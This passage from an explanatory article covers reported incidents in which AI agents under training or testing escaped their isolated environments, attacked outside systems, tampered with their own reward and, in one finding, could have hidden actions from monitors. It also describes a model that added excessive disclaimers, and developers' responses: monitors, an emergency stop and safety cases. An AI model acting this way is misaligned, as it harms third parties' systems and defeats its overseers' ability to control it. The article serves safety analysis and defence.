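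| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks, and longer for some |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models with tools, after the September incident | 11 days, until 1 October |

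OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the date of the August restart, and Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* gives the length of the last pause. Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of new models by six weeks, but InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that it did so independently of any safety incidents.

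The new safeguards resemble those for robots. Anthropic's monitor works as an action filter. If a model tries to leave its test environment, the monitor blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access. Agents trained this way must practise on substitutes, which differ from the live internet much as a simulator differs from a real hospital.

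OpenAI also built an emergency stop. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, its monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes in the September incident, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued until staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*. An agent that makes one tool call every ten seconds could make 900 in that time. The new system, Control Room, cuts off a job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, which would limit the same agent to three or four more calls. One call is enough to publish a file or cancel an order, so an emergency stop can't replace a filter for irreversible steps.

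### Safety cases before training

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. On 29 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which extends the idea to the reinforcement learning stage, before a finished system exists.

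OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Under the guidelines, developers should remove faulty tasks from the training data, penalise attempts to exploit the test environment, and use models from the current run to look for weaknesses in their own isolation. They should also keep records that agents can't alter, and pause a run automatically after a serious alert. OpenAI calls safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

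*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. At the end of that month, OpenAI proposed that all developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (News, 2026). The proposal does not specify how this would be enforced.

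A safety case that relies on several safeguards needs evidence that they fail independently. Suppose the hospital argues that its ordering agent can't affect real orders during training, because isolation, monitoring and the agent's own training each fail in only one run in 100. All three would fail together in one run in a million if the failures were independent, but the rate could be close to one in 100 if a capable agent that gets past one safeguard can usually get past the others.

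OpenAI's experience suggests that independence is hard to establish. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the company's own testing agents found weaknesses in almost every service that still had a limited internet connection. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that they had not verified the fixes.

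### Unsafe exploration or a wrong objective

Amodei and colleagues distinguished unsafe exploration from a wrong objective, which suggests two explanations for the incidents. The agents may have been exploring, as training encourages them to, in places where their actions had real effects. In that case, isolation and approval steps would prevent most of the harm. Or training may have taught them to put a high score ahead of other people's property, in which case they need better feedback.

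Several facts support the first explanation. In Anthropic's three incidents, the test environment had internet access by mistake, and Anthropic acknowledges that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence. The models were told they had no internet access, and one fictional target had the same name as a real website. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

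The strongest evidence of a wrong objective comes from experiments that tested different models in the same surroundings. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could have. In simulated tests, this model left its isolated environment, attacked simulated outside systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before that training, and several released models, did not misbehave to the same degree. Rewarding cheating can therefore produce such behaviour, but the experiments don't establish that it caused the real incidents, and Anthropic doesn't claim that it was the only cause.

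OpenAI ran a similar comparison based on the Hugging Face incident, described in *Path to Astra*. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach off-limits targets in 56% of simulated tests, while the newer Astra never did. Astra's training included several changes, one of which was more careful grading during reinforcement learning, so the test can't isolate the effect of better feedback. Astra may also have been better at recognising a test, which is one reason OpenAI advises developers to track whether models notice they are being tested.

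If Claude thought the systems it entered were simulated, it harmed real systems without knowing the consequences, as a robot might on an unfamiliar route. If it knew they were real and carried on, a better description of the environment would not have stopped it. Anthropic's preliminary view is that the models were reckless and also engaged in motivated reasoning, explaining away signs that the systems were real. Anthropic is still changing details of the environment and rerunning the models to find out how much they knew.

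Anthropic attributes its incidents to failures of both security and alignment. The following classification of the individual incidents is the author's own.

| Incident | Did containment fail? | Had the agent learned a wrong objective? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents and Hugging Face | Yes | Probably, given how often GPT-5.6 Sol sought similar targets in later tests |
| Anthropic's three incidents | Yes | Partly, but it depends on what the models believed |
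| UK test of Claude Mythos 5 | No, the testers had deliberately provided internet access | Probably |
| Meta's model | Yes | Unclear |
| OpenAI's research model in September | Yes | Unclear, because it was still in training |

Strictly speaking, only the September incident is a case of unsafe exploration during learning. The others happened in tests, where the agents were applying what they had already learned. But a containment failure during training can also teach an agent the wrong objective. If the ordering agent succeeds at a task by opening patient records and the grader checks only the result, that attempt scores above the group's average and the agent becomes more likely to do it again. Isolation that keeps the agent from opening the records also keeps training from reinforcing that behaviour.

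Better feedback is hard to provide at this scale. In spring 2026, Anthropic was producing training environments faster than it could check them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in over 10% of the environments in use. Even then, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms. In an earlier run, a reward meant to encourage honesty had led a model to add too many disclaimers, and Anthropic discarded three days of training.

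A hospital can avoid most harm while its ordering agent learns by training it on a disconnected copy of the pharmacy system. But to do its job, the agent must eventually place and cancel real orders. It might then mistake a patient's second dose for a duplicate order and try to cancel it. A pharmacist who approves each cancellation can catch this mistake, provided the agent submits the cancellation for approval and the pharmacist has time to check it.
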